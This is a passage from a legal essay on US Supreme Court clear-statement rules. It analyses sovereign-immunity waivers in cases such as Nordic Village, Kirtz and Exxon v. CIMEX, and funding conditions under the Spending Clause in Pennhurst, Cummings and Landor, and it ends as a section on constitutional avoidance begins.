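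*Dubin v. United States* (2023) shows more plainly how context can narrow a criminal law. A federal statute adds two years in prison for anyone who "uses" another person's identification "in relation to" certain frauds. Dubin had overbilled a public health programme, and the bill naturally included the patient's details. Congress had named the offence "aggravated identity theft", and the Court held that Dubin had not committed it because misusing the patient's identity was not central to the fraud. As in *Bond*, the Court relied on the label to read broad words narrowly. But the meaning of "uses" and "in relation to" can vary with context in a way that a detailed definition cannot, and the Court did not need a rule about federalism.

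A recent defence of federalism canons may not support *Bond* much either. In *The Federalism Canons as Ordinary Interpretation*, Bellia and Clark (2026) argue that these canons apply rules older than the Constitution. Under those rules, courts read a law to take a right or power from a government only if it did so clearly or by unavoidable implication. Their examples include a state's immunity from suit and its control over its own structure, the issue in *Gregory*. Convicting Bond under federal law would have taken no such right or power from Pennsylvania, which could still have prosecuted her for assault.

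Roberts left later courts ample room to read the decision narrowly. He called the case "curious" and "unusual", said that his analysis was "appropriately limited", and relied on an "exceptional convergence of factors". A prosecutor can distinguish *Bond* by showing that one of those factors is missing, for example that the statute's definition matches its label. The Marquette University Law School post still predicted that many defence lawyers would quote the opinion's language about local crime. Gorsuch, writing only for himself, cited *Bond* well outside criminal law, in the tariff case, as proof that the Court already uses clear-statement rules to enforce the Constitution.

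## Nordic Village, Kirtz and the right to sue a government

*Bond* left some doubt about whether a broad statutory definition can count as clear text. The Supreme Court has faced much the same problem in lawsuits against governments, and has usually treated a definition as clear enough if it names the government. Nobody can sue the United States for money unless Congress has waived federal sovereign immunity. Under the unequivocal-expression requirement, a court finds a waiver only if no plausible reading of the statutory text preserves the immunity. The requirement governs both whether a statute waives immunity and which claims and remedies the waiver covers.

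### The tax payment in Nordic Village

A company called Nordic Village filed for bankruptcy in March 1984. About four months later one of its officers, Josef Lah, drew $26,000 from its account and used $20,000 of it to pay his own federal taxes. The company's trustee, whose job was to gather its assets for the creditors, sued the Internal Revenue Service to get the $20,000 back. Three lower courts ruled for the trustee. In *United States v. Nordic Village, Inc.* (1992), the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two.

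The case depended on section 106 of the Bankruptcy Code. Subsections (a) and (b) plainly allowed some money claims against a government, but only in response to a claim the government itself had made. The trustee had to rely on subsection (c), which applied "notwithstanding any assertion of sovereign immunity" and contained two paragraphs. The first made every Code provision that used the word "creditor", "entity" or "governmental unit" apply to governments. The second made a court's determination of an issue under those provisions binding on governments. The Code's provision for recovering improper payments used the word "entity", so the trustee argued that it applied to the tax authorities as it did to anyone else.

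Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, found two readings under which the trustee would lose. One reads the paragraphs together, so that the first identifies the disputes a court may hear and the second defines what the court may do about them. A court could then decide how much tax a bankrupt company owed, and its decision would bind the government, but it could not order the Treasury to pay anyone. This reading fits the wording because subsections (a) and (b) refer to a "claim", which the Code defines as a right to payment, while (c) refers only to determining issues. It also gives the second paragraph a purpose, whereas the trustee could not explain why Congress had written that paragraph if the first already exposed governments to every remedy in the Code.

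The other reading relies on the opening words of subsection (c), "Except as provided in subsections (a) and (b)", which could mean that a bankrupt company's money claims were allowed only under (a) or (b).

Scalia claimed only that both readings were plausible, not that either was the best. That was enough, because the trustee needed text that ruled them out. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting with Justice Harry Blackmun, thought the literal text decided the case for the trustee. He added that the section's sponsors had told Congress it would let trustees recover certain improper payments from governments. Scalia refused to consider those statements, reasoning that a committee report cannot supply clarity that the text lacks.

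The text seems to have been unclear, since three years earlier, in a case against Connecticut, eight justices had split evenly over whether the same words allowed a money recovery. Scalia's first reading is strong enough that he might have reached the same result without a special rule, but the rule meant he did not have to show that this reading was better than the trustee's.

### The credit report in Kirtz

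*Department of Agriculture Rural Development Rural Housing Service v. Kirtz* (2024) concerned a loan from a federal housing agency. Reginald Kirtz said he had repaid it by mid-2018, but that the agency kept telling TransUnion, a credit reporting company, that he was behind on his payments. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Since 1996, the Act has required a "person" who supplies credit information to investigate when a consumer disputes it and to correct mistakes, and has let consumers sue those who don't.

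The table compares the words of the two statutes.

| | Bankruptcy Code, section 106(c), in *Nordic Village* | Fair Credit Reporting Act, in *Kirtz* |
|---|---|---|
| Words covering the government | Provisions containing certain words apply "to governmental units" | "Person" includes any "government or governmental subdivision or agency" |
| Words about the remedy | A court's "determination" of an issue "binds governmental units" | Consumers may recover damages from "any person" who breaks the Act's requirements |
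| Words about immunity | "notwithstanding any assertion of sovereign immunity" | None |
| Plausible reading without money damages | Yes, the court may settle issues but not order payment | None that respects the definition |
| Result | Immunity from the money claim remains | Consumers may sue for damages |

The statute in *Kirtz* passed the clear-statement test without mentioning sovereign immunity, although the statute in *Nordic Village* had mentioned it and failed. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous Court in *Kirtz*, explained that Congress can waive immunity either by saying outright that it is doing so or by creating a right to sue and explicitly making it available against a government. If Congress does the second, a court that dismissed the suit because of immunity would cancel the claim that Congress had authorised.

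The government's lawyers disputed this conclusion. They argued that a right to sue needs a separate provision about immunity, but Gorsuch replied that a right to sue can lift immunity by itself if Congress explicitly makes it available against a government. They also argued that the Act would still be useful if consumers could sue only private lenders. That was true, but no precedent required a waiver to be a provision's only function, and Gorsuch thought such a rule would come close to requiring magic words. The lawyers conceded that the text would have been clear if Congress had put the full definition of "person" in the sections on lawsuits. Congress had instead defined the word in another section and applied that definition throughout the relevant part of the Act, and Gorsuch saw no reason why this should matter.

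In Kirtz, the government argued that the word "person" in the Fair Credit Reporting Act could not always include federal agencies. The Act makes it a crime for any "person" to obtain consumer information under false pretences, and the government said that prosecuting a federal agency would be absurd. Gorsuch assumed that it would be, but answered that an absurd result under one section does not let a court ignore the definition in another section where it works well. Allowing suits against federal agencies made sense because they are among the country's largest suppliers of credit information.

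None of these arguments offered a plausible alternative meaning for the words Kirtz relied on. Scalia's readings in *Nordic Village* used every phrase in subsection (c), whereas the government in *Kirtz* needed the Court to set aside part of a definition. Gorsuch called statutory definitions "virtually conclusive" and said the Court would not depart from one merely because it differed from ordinary meaning. This is hard to reconcile with *Bond*, where the Court narrowed an explicit definition largely because it was so much broader than the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon".

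### How much a waiver covers

A statute can clearly allow suits against the government and still leave doubt about what a successful plaintiff can recover, as in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012). The Social Security Administration had given other federal officials the medical records of Stanmore Cooper, a pilot with HIV. He sued under the Privacy Act, which makes the United States liable for "actual damages" when an agency breaks certain rules intentionally or wilfully. He claimed humiliation and distress but no financial loss. The trial court found that the government had violated the Act but ruled that he could recover nothing for that kind of harm.

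The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to three. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that "actual damages" means different things in different laws and sometimes covers only financial loss. He compared the Privacy Act with the law of defamation, which distinguishes general damages, available without proof of financial loss, from special damages, which require it. Congress had declined to authorise general damages in the Act, so he inferred that "actual damages" meant special damages. He accepted that Cooper's broader reading was conceivable, but adopted the narrower one because Congress had not spoken unequivocally.

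Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the ordinary meaning of "actual damages" clearly included any injury a plaintiff could prove. According to Hogan Lovells' *Supreme Court Holds Privacy Act Recovery Only Available When There Is Economic Loss*, she also relied on the Act's purpose of preventing breaches that could cause "embarrassment". This is a strong point, because the main harm from revealing someone's medical history is often not financial. *Cooper* shows the force of the clear-statement requirement better than *Nordic Village* does, because a judge looking only for the better reading could easily have sided with Cooper.

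*United States v. Miller* (2025) raised a different problem about the extent of a waiver. Congress had rewritten section 106 in 1994 to overrule *Nordic Village*, as the federal district court in Arizona noted in *In re Krystal Energy Co.* (2002). The new text abrogates immunity "with respect to" a list of the Code's provisions. The facts of *Miller* resembled those of *Nordic Village*. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides United States v. Miller* (2025), shareholders of a Utah business had used about $145,000 of its money to pay their own federal taxes. The trustee wanted it back, but this time the payments had been made too long before the bankruptcy for the Code's own two-year rule on fraudulent transfers to cover them.

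The trustee therefore used section 544(b). *Supreme Court Resolves Section 544 Sovereign Immunity Question* (Lowenthal, 2025) describes this provision as letting a trustee use the rights of a creditor who could undo the payment under other law, such as a state's fraudulent transfer law. But sovereign immunity would have prevented any creditor of the Utah company from using state law to recover money from the United States. The trustee argued that section 106 removed this obstacle too, since section 544 was on its list.

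The Court rejected the argument by eight votes to one, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Miller*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson held that section 106 lets a court hear the trustee's claim but does not change what the trustee must prove. The trustee still had to identify a creditor who could have undone the payment. She relied partly on section 106's statement that it creates no new substantive claim, and objected that the trustee's reading would turn the section into "a liability-creating provision", as Rochelle's Daily Wire, a bankruptcy newsletter, reports. Gorsuch dissented. He considered immunity only a defence, so the payment remained voidable under Utah law once Congress had removed that defence.

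*Miller* is less informative than *Cooper* about the strength of the clear-statement rule, because the sentence about new claims gave Jackson a good textual reason for her answer. But it does show that a plaintiff still needs a valid claim after immunity is lifted.

### Suits against states

The Court developed much of this test in suits against states. In 1964 it let workers sue a railway owned by Alabama under a statute that covered "every" interstate railway but did not mention states. It abandoned that approach in *Atascadero State Hospital v. Scanlon* (1985). Douglas Scanlon said that a California state hospital had refused to hire him because he had diabetes and was blind in one eye. The federal Rehabilitation Act authorized suits against "any recipient of Federal assistance", and the hospital received federal money. By five votes to four, the Court held that such general words did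 not abrogate California's immunity. In *Kirtz*, the federal government argued that this decision set a more demanding rule, but Gorsuch read it as requiring only that Congress at least mention the government it wants to expose to suit.

*Dellmuth v. Muth* (1989) went further by excluding legislative history. A Pennsylvania father sought reimbursement for private schooling under the Education of the Handicapped Act of 1975. The Act placed duties directly on the states and let dissatisfied parents sue, but did not explicitly say that they could sue a state. Justice Anthony Kennedy, again for a majority of five, accepted that states were logical defendants under such a scheme, but regarded this as only a permissible inference. He also saw no use for legislative history, because a court doesn't need it when the text is unmistakable and can't rely on it otherwise.

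*Kirtz* applied the same reasoning in reverse, holding that silence in the legislative history cannot defeat a clear text. That holding undercuts the 1973 decision about Missouri's state employees, which had relied on such silence. Gorsuch did not overrule that decision, but he said the Court had since repeatedly disavowed its method.

*Sossamon v. Texas* (2011) concerned a federal law on prisoners' religious rights that named the states but was vague about the remedy. The law applied to states that accepted federal prison money. It let prisoners obtain "appropriate relief against a government", and defined "government" to include a state. Harvey Sossamon, a Texas prisoner, sought damages, complaining that prison rules kept him from worship. The Court held, by six votes to two, that Texas had not consented to pay damages when it took the money. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that what is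 "appropriate" depends on context, and that damages might well be inappropriate against a sovereign state. Sotomayor replied in dissent that damages are an ordinary form of relief. The Court returned to the same words in *Landor*, a case about individual prison officials.

Even a clear statute may not allow a suit against a state, because the Court has held that Congress cannot abrogate state immunity by using its power over interstate commerce. The government argued in *Kirtz* that the definition of "person" could not be read literally, because it covered states as well as federal agencies and so might be unconstitutional in part. Gorsuch replied that a court first asks what the statute clearly provides and only then whether Congress had the power to provide it. A state might therefore have a constitutional defence that a federal agency lacks.

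### Tribes, Puerto Rico and Cuba

The Court has applied the same test to other kinds of government. In *Lac du Flambeau Band v. Coughlin* (2023), Brian Coughlin had borrowed $1,100 from a lender owned by a Native American tribe and later filed for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy ordinarily halts debt collection, but he said the lender kept pressing him so hard that he attempted suicide. He sought damages, and the tribe claimed immunity. Coughlin relied on the version of section 106 that Congress enacted in response to *Nordic Village*, and the majority held that its catch-all for other governments was clear enough to remove the tribe's immunity.

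A month earlier, in *Financial Oversight and Management Board for Puerto Rico v. Centro de Periodismo Investigativo* (2023), the Court had reached the opposite result under a different statute. Congress created the board in 2016 to supervise Puerto Rico's finances, and a group of investigative journalists sued to obtain its documents. The Court assumed without deciding that the board shared any immunity Puerto Rico had. The 2016 Act specified which federal court should hear suits against the board and restricted some remedies, so Congress evidently expected such suits. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for eight justices, held that these provisions did not lift the board's immunity. Other federal laws, including civil-rights laws, already allowed suits against governments, and the provisions made sense as rules for those suits. The 2016 Act neither said that it lifted the board's immunity nor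 created a claim against it.

In *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Corporación CIMEX, S. A. (Cuba)* (2026), the justices disagreed about what these precedents required. Cuba had confiscated an Exxon refinery and more than a hundred service stations in 1960 and passed them to state-owned companies. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 lets Americans sue "any person" who traffics in property that Cuba confiscated, and defines "person" to include "any agency or instrumentality of a foreign state". Exxon sued the Cuban companies for more than $1 billion. The companies invoked the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, which protects foreign states and their companies from suit unless an exception in the Act applies. The exceptions that might have helped Exxon required some commercial activity or direct effect in the United States.

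The Court held by six votes to three that Exxon did not need an exception. Justice Brett Kavanaugh first applied the formula from *Kirtz*, since Congress had created a claim and explicitly applied it to companies owned by foreign states. He added that the Helms-Burton Act wrote the American embargo on Cuba into law, so hardly any plaintiff could show the necessary commercial link with the United States. The Act sends suits to the federal courts under their general jurisdiction, not under the 1976 law. It also lets the president suspend suits, much as the executive effectively decided questions of foreign immunity before 1976.

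Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought Kavanaugh had oversimplified *Kirtz*. As she read it, a right to sue a government lifts immunity only if the right would otherwise be useless. No general statute supplied exceptions to a federal agency's immunity, so a consumer could never have used the credit-reporting Act against an agency unless the Act itself lifted immunity. Exxon did have a general statute with exceptions, and the trial court had found that one of them applied, although the court of appeals wanted more facts. The right to sue would also remain useful against private investors, whom she saw as Congress's main target. She also noted that Congress had considered and dropped an amendment that would have created a new exception for these cases.

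Kavanaugh had a fair answer on the dropped amendment, since the early draft had also allowed suits against foreign states themselves, and insisting on its wording would amount to requiring magic words. But Kagan's reading of the statutes is at least plausible, and under *Nordic Village* a plausible reading that preserves immunity should win. Kavanaugh's points about the embargo and the president's powers are good reasons to think Congress wanted these suits to go ahead, but they are inferences from the statute's design, much like the one Kennedy found insufficient in *Dellmuth*. Kavanaugh also left open whether the Act lifts the immunity of companies owned by countries other than Cuba. The definition covers them equally, so the *Kirtz* formula would have settled that question if it were sufficient alone.

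### Lost remedies and public money

Stevens's dissent in *Nordic Village* gives the main objection to the clear-statement approach. Someone had taken a company's money, the government had received it, and the creditors bore the loss because a court could imagine another reading of the statute. Stevens accepted that Congress could write more clearly in future, but thought this did not excuse refusing to determine what it had meant in an existing law. Cooper's case was similar. Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Precludes Recovery for Mental and Emotional Distress in Privacy Act Claims* observes that he was left without recourse for an unlawful disclosure of his medical information.

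The usual reply is that damages are paid with public money, and only the legislature may agree to pay it. The Court had allowed a suit in 1983 to recover seized property that still belonged to the debtor, but Scalia distinguished that from a suit for payment from the Treasury. Gorsuch likewise derived the clear-statement rule in *Kirtz* from the principle that Congress, not the courts, has the power to waive immunity. If a court wrongly finds a waiver, taxpayers must pay for a liability that their representatives never accepted.

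This is a good reason for caution when nobody can tell what Congress decided. It is less convincing when strong evidence outside the text shows that Congress did consent, because a court that ignores the evidence withholds money the legislature had agreed to pay. The amount is also not always large. Stevens quoted a federal commission's 1973 report, which used Treasury data to show that the government's liens and priorities in bankruptcy brought in an insignificant part of its budget. The Court had once been more generous to plaintiffs, and in 1955 Justice Felix Frankfurter warned it not to become "a self-constituted guardian of the Treasury".

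Protecting the federal budget also cannot explain why the same test applies to tribes and foreign companies. Kagan argued for strictness in *Exxon* because Congress had enacted a comprehensive law on foreign immunity that generally follows international practice. Exxon may not collect any money even though the Court ruled for it, since foreign governments have a separate immunity that protects their property from seizure after a judgment.

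The objection is strongest for statutes that Congress passed before the Court adopted its present test. When Congress passed the education law in *Dellmuth* in 1975, ten years before *Atascadero*, it had no reason to think that it needed to name the states in the provision on lawsuits. It had much more warning in 1996, when it let consumers sue "any person" under an Act that already defined "person" to include the government.

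## Pennhurst, Cummings, Landor and conditions on federal money

Much of the federal law that governs state hospitals, schools and prisons applies only because the states take federal money. The Constitution lets Congress raise taxes to provide for the "general Welfare", and the Supreme Court reads this provision, known as the Spending Clause, as a power to spend but not to regulate. But Congress can offer a state money on condition that the state does something Congress might have no power to order, and the state can refuse the offer. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court upheld a law that withheld some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol.

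A condition on federal money binds only those who accept it, so the Court compares it with a term in a contract. Justice Neil Gorsuch set out the comparison in *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026). Courts do not enforce a contract that someone signed under duress, and they read ambiguous terms against the party that drafted them. Similarly, Congress may not put so much financial pressure on a state that the state has no real choice, and it must state its conditions unambiguously. The second requirement, the clear-notice rule, is a clear-statement rule with an unusually direct justification, since a state cannot knowingly agree to a term it cannot recognise as one.

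### The rights that did not bind Pennsylvania

The leading case is *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). Pennhurst was a Pennsylvania institution that housed about 1,200 people with intellectual disabilities. One of them, Terri Lee Halderman, sued in 1974 on behalf of all the residents. The trial court found, and nobody disputed, that staff often abused or drugged residents and that some residents had lost physical and intellectual skills while living there. It ordered the state to close Pennhurst eventually. The court of appeals upheld most of the order, though not the closure. It relied on a 1975 federal statute that no one had argued in the trial court.

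That statute, the Developmentally Disabled Assistance and Bill of Rights Act, gave states grants to plan and improve services. In one section, Congress listed "findings", including that people with developmental disabilities "have a right to appropriate treatment, services, and habilitation" (education and training for people who are not ill), and that they should receive treatment in the setting that least restricts their liberty.

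Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority in *Pennhurst*, held that these findings created no rights that a court could enforce. Other sections of the Act required states to do particular things "as a condition" of receiving assistance, but the section containing the findings did not. The federal department that ran the programme had said it could not withhold money from a state that ignored the findings, and a committee of both houses had dropped such a penalty from the bill. Rehnquist also doubted that Congress meant to make states provide appropriate treatment in the least restrictive setting, because the roughly $1.6 million Pennsylvania received under the Act in 1976 was far too little to pay for it.

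Rehnquist then added the clear-notice rule, which asks only whether Congress wrote clearly enough for a state to make an informed choice. Whether Pennsylvania would have accepted the duty did not matter. He thought the rule applied with most force when a state could not tell how much it was promising, as in this case, where nobody could say what "appropriate" treatment would require. He also said that Congress could not surprise states with new conditions after they had taken the money.

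Justice Byron White, dissenting on this point with Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, had a good textual reply. Each state had to submit a plan for federal approval, with assurances that programmes assisted under the Act would protect residents' human rights "consistent with" the section containing the findings. The assurances were plainly a condition of the grant. Rehnquist answered that they covered only assisted programmes and that Pennhurst received no money under the Act. He left the lower court to decide what the assurances required. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but thought the assurances gave the findings modest legal force. He warned against treating an enacted law as meaningless.

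Rehnquist gave so many ordinary interpretive reasons for his reading that the clear-notice rule may not have changed the result. He also relied heavily on committee reports and floor speeches. The rule in 1981 was therefore not yet as strict as the test for suits against states that the Court adopted four years later in *Atascadero*.

### From duties to remedies

In *Pennhurst* the Court used the rule to decide whether a state had a duty. It later used the same reasoning to decide what a recipient must pay for breaking a duty that undoubtedly exists.

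*Barnes v. Gorman* (2002) arose after police in Kansas City arrested Jeffrey Gorman, who used a wheelchair, and strapped him to a bench in a van not equipped for wheelchairs. He fell on the way and was seriously hurt. A jury awarded him more than $1 million in compensatory damages and $1.2 million in punitive damages. The disability laws he relied on borrowed their remedies from an earlier civil-rights statute that did not mention damages. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that recipients of federal money have notice of the remedies named in the statute and of those "traditionally available in suits for breach of contract". Compensation is a normal remedy for breach of contract but punitive damages are not, so Gorman could keep only the compensatory award. All nine justices agreed with that result, though Justice John Paul Stevens wrote separately to object that the contract reasoning was novel.

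This clear-statement rule is odd because a statute can satisfy it without mentioning damages. In a suit against the United States, that silence would normally leave immunity in place. In *Barnes*, contract law supplied the notice missing from the statutory text, and Gorman recovered a large sum.

*Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006) was closer to the usual pattern. Federal law requires states that accept special-education money to provide suitable schooling for children with disabilities. Parents who win a dispute with a school district may recover "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". The Murphys won and asked for about $29,000 to pay their educational consultant. Justice Samuel Alito held that a state official reading the statute would not have learned that the state might owe experts' fees. The committee that settled the final text had written that the phrase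 was meant to include expert witnesses' fees, which was strong evidence of what Congress wanted, but Alito thought this was not enough when the text itself gave no clear notice.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result because the Court had already read similar fee provisions narrowly, but she objected to the use of *Pennhurst*. That case concerned an unexpected duty to run an expensive programme, whereas nobody doubted that Arlington had to educate the Murphys' son. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, likewise thought that states needed clear notice of their main obligations but not of every detail. Their argument has some force, since a state is unlikely to turn down billions of dollars for special education over an occasional consultant's fee. But the majority's position is easier to apply, because courts would otherwise have to guess which costs were large enough to matter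 to a state.

### Emotional distress and the law of contract

Jane Cummings, who is deaf and legally blind, asked a Texas physical-therapy business for a sign-language interpreter. It refused and suggested other ways of communicating. Because the business took federal health-care payments, two federal laws barred it from discriminating against her because of her disability. Cummings sued for humiliation and emotional distress, as SCOTUSblog reports. The Court held 6–3 in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller, P.L.L.C.* (2022) that she could not recover damages for emotional harm.

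Neither statute specified remedies, so Chief Justice John Roberts applied the test from *Barnes*. Because damages for emotional distress are not generally available for breach of contract, he concluded that a recipient would not have known it was accepting liability for them, and so had not consented to it.

Contract law does have an exception for contracts on personal matters, where a breach is particularly likely to cause serious distress, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That Emotional Distress Damages Are Not Recoverable*, an account by the firm that represented the business. Standard examples are contracts to bury a relative or lodge a guest at an inn. Roberts thought this exception was too unusual to give a recipient notice, because a recipient could be expected to know the general rules of contract remedies but not the exceptions. He pointed out that contract law also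 allows punitive damages in exceptional cases, yet *Barnes* had refused them.

Breyer accepted the comparison with contracts but chose different ones. Most contracts are commercial, and breaking them usually causes financial loss, whereas breaking a promise not to discriminate is most likely to cause humiliation. According to the Federalist Society, he argued that the contracts most like these statutes did allow damages for distress. FBT Gibbons' *Court Limits Damages Recovery in Private Actions Under the Rehabilitation Act* notes that he also distinguished *Barnes*, because damages for distress compensate a victim and do not punish anyone.

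Roberts and Breyer disagree about how specifically to describe the contract. The usual rule excludes damages for emotional distress if the agreement is simply a contract, but the exception fits well if it is a promise to treat people with equal dignity. Roberts's approach is more predictable, but Breyer's seems closer to the reason for the rule. Courts leave distress out of commercial cases largely because the parties did not have it in mind, and it is hard to believe that a business that knows discrimination is unlawful would not expect it to cause distress.

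*Cummings* also extended the protection beyond governments. The defendant was a private business, so the Court could not rely on the dignity of a state or the balance of federal power to justify the result. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Gorsuch, preferred a reason that does not depend on contracts. Courts had inferred the right to sue under these statutes, and he thought Congress, not the courts, should decide whether to expand it.

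### Who may enforce a condition

Even if a funding condition is clear enough to bind a recipient, the people it protects may not be able to sue. The usual remedy for a violation is for the federal government to cut off the money. People who do sue often rely on section 1983, an 1871 law that allows suits against those who use state authority to deprive others of rights secured by federal law. They must show that the condition gives them such a right.

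*Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025) arose after South Carolina excluded Planned Parenthood from Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people on low incomes, because it performed abortions. A patient who wanted other care from its doctors sued. Federal law requires a state's Medicaid plan to let patients obtain care from any qualified provider. Gorsuch, writing for six justices, held that this provision set out what states must put in their plans but did not clearly give patients a right to enforce it. He contrasted it with a federal nursing home law that expressly mentioned residents' rights and that the Court had allowed a resident's family to enforce two years earlier. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, thought a provision guaranteeing each eligible individual a choice of provider was about individual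 rights in any ordinary sense.

The 1975 Act in *Pennhurst* used the word "right" but did not make respect for that right a condition of funding. *Medina* was almost the reverse, since the Medicaid law made the choice of provider a condition but did not call it a right. After both decisions, if Congress wants individuals to be able to sue a state over a grant, it needs to state clearly that the requirement is a condition of the money and that individuals have a right to it.

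### The prison officers in Landor

For about 20 years, Damon Landor, a Rastafarian, had kept a religious vow not to cut his hair, which reached his knees. He served a short sentence in Louisiana in 2020, and the first two facilities respected the vow. With three weeks left, officials moved him to a third, and he brought a copy of a federal appeals court decision that required Louisiana prisons to accommodate Rastafarians' hair. According to his complaint, a guard threw it in the trash. Two guards then handcuffed him to a chair, held him down and shaved his head.

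Landor sued under the law at issue in *Sossamon*, the Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act of 2000, which forbids state prisons that accept federal money from substantially burdening prisoners' religion without a compelling reason. He had left prison, so an order to change the grooming policy would not have helped him, and *Sossamon* ruled out damages from the state. He could seek damages only from the individual officers. The Act's "appropriate relief" provision covers them too, because the Act defines "government" to include state officials and anyone else acting under state authority.

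The Court had interpreted nearly identical words in *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020). Several Muslim men sued federal agents under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, alleging that the agents had put them on the No Fly List because they refused to inform on other Muslims. The Court held unanimously that the men could seek damages from the agents personally, since damages have long been a normal remedy in suits against officials. But the 1993 Act does not depend on anyone's acceptance of money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), Congress enacted it under its powers to protect constitutional rights. After the Court ruled that the 1993 Act could not apply to the states, Congress wrote the 2000 Act for prisons and land use, relying mainly on its spending power for prisons.

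Because of this difference, the Court held six to three that officers who had not agreed to face suits under the Act could not be personally liable. Gorsuch reasoned that the spending power does not let Congress regulate people directly, so every penalty beyond the loss of funds requires the consent of the person who bears it. Louisiana's prison department had accepted the money and its conditions, but the officers had made no agreement with the federal government.

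Landor argued that the officers were the department's agents. Gorsuch replied that an employee does not become liable for an employer's broken contract merely by working there. Landor also pointed out that federal money helped pay the officers' salaries. Gorsuch thought this argument would let Congress regulate almost anyone who had ever been paid with formerly federal money, including university coaches and doctors.

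A third argument relied on Congress's power to pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for using its other powers. In *Sabri v. United States* (2004), the Court had relied on that power to uphold a law against bribing officials of organisations that receive federal funds, even though the people offering bribes had not agreed to any funding conditions. Gorsuch distinguished *Sabri* on the ground that the bribery law protects the federal money itself, whereas suits like Landor's protect religious practice.

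### A limit that clear wording cannot remove

Jackson, again joined by Sotomayor and Kagan, first argued that the text plainly allowed damages against officers, both because of *Tanzin* and because prisons can defeat other remedies by transferring or releasing the prisoner. She said the Court had previously used the contract analogy only to help interpret statutes, by requiring clear notice and filling gaps about remedies. The majority, she said, had turned it into a limit on what Congress may do "no matter how clearly Congress speaks".

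She seems right about the nature of the change. Gorsuch declined to decide whether "appropriate relief" ever includes money and went straight to the constitutional question, so the decision does not depend on any defect in the Act's drafting. Courts normally try to settle a case on the statute first, but he argued that this practice is not mechanical and that the question he answered was the narrower one.

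The table compares the cases by the wording that would probably have changed each result. This wording is illustrative and does not come from the opinions.

| Case | What the Court refused | Words that would probably have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| *Pennhurst* | A duty to provide appropriate treatment | "As a condition of this grant, each State shall provide" the treatment |
| *Barnes* | Punitive damages | "including punitive damages" |
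| *Arlington* | Fees for an expert | "attorneys' and experts' fees" |
| *Cummings* | Damages for emotional distress | "including damages for emotional distress" |
| *Medina* | A patient's suit over the choice of provider | "Each patient has a right, enforceable in court, to choose" |
| *Landor* | Damages from individual prison officers | None, unless the officers consent or the state makes its own law |

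In the first five cases, Congress could solve the problem by amending the statute. In *Landor*, however, even an entirely clear sentence making every state prison officer personally liable would fail. Gorsuch described two arrangements that would work. Congress could require the state, as a condition of funding, to have its officers sign separate agreements accepting liability, or to pass its own law letting prisoners sue them. Both need careful drafting, but neither takes effect until someone other than Congress acts.

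Jackson considered these alternatives empty formalities because officers already know that they must obey federal law, and signing a paper to that effect would make no meaningful difference. She also noted that the drinkers under 21 in *Dole* had not consented to anything. Gorsuch reasonably answered that South Dakota would have used its own authority to raise the drinking age and that Congress had created no claim against drinkers. His treatment of existing statutes is less satisfactory. Jackson listed laws that let the federal government fine doctors in federally funded hospitals who negligently break rules on emergency care, and nursing-home employees who falsify assessments of residents. Gorsuch did not discuss those laws, and it is not obvious how they would survive if consent is always necessary.

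The majority can still say it followed the logic of *Pennhurst*. If states must have clear notice because consent makes a condition binding, a person who never consented has a stronger objection than one who consented to something vague. This argument is consistent, but it makes clarity only one part of a broader requirement. McConnell, in *The Conditions of Federal Funding After Landor*, describes the decision as a move from "contract analogy toward contract reality". She adds that getting individual consent from large numbers of employees may be impractical, and that some states might refuse the money.

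The clear-notice rule still governs what a recipient itself has agreed to. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could amend the 2000 Act to clearly waive state immunity, which would let prisoners recover damages from the state instead of its officers. For now, a prisoner in Landor's position has no claim for damages under the Act against the state or its officers, though Louisiana's lawyers told the Court that he might have one under state law. According to Jackson, prisoners in local jails can still recover damages from the city or county that runs the jail, because local governments have no sovereign immunity and have accepted the money themselves.

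## Zadvydas, Jennings and the avoidance of constitutional questions

In *Landor*, the Court ruled on the Constitution without first settling what the statute meant. Under constitutional avoidance, by contrast, a court chooses a reading of the statute that avoids a constitutional problem raised by another reading. In classical avoidance, the court concludes that one plausible reading would violate the Constitution and adopts another so that the statute survives. In modern avoidance, the court needs only a serious doubt that the first reading is constitutional, and it never decides whether that doubt was justified.

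Suppose a judge slightly prefers the broader of two plausible readings but sees a 30% chance that it is unconstitutional. Under classical avoidance, the judge has to resolve the constitutional question and will probably apply the broader reading. Under modern avoidance, if a 30% chance counts as a serious doubt, the judge can adopt the narrower reading without resolving the question, even though Congress was probably entitled to enact the broader one.

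### From saving statutes to avoiding doubts

The older, classical form appears in *Hooper v. California* (1895), a case about insurance from out-of-state companies, where the Court called it an elementary rule that judges must try every reasonable construction that would save a statute from being unconstitutional. Justice Clarence Thomas, in his dissent in *Clark v. Martinez* (2005), traced the modern form to *United States v. Delaware & Hudson Co.* (1909). A 1906 law barred railways from carrying goods they owned or had an interest in, and the government read this to cover coal from mining companies whose shares the railways held. Justice Edward White rejected that reading because it raised grave constitutional questions. He reasoned that the old rule could hardly require a court to hold a statute unconstitutional and then announce that the holding had been unnecessary. His objection to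 the wasted effort was fair, but under his approach courts no longer had to decide whether the reading they rejected was unconstitutional.

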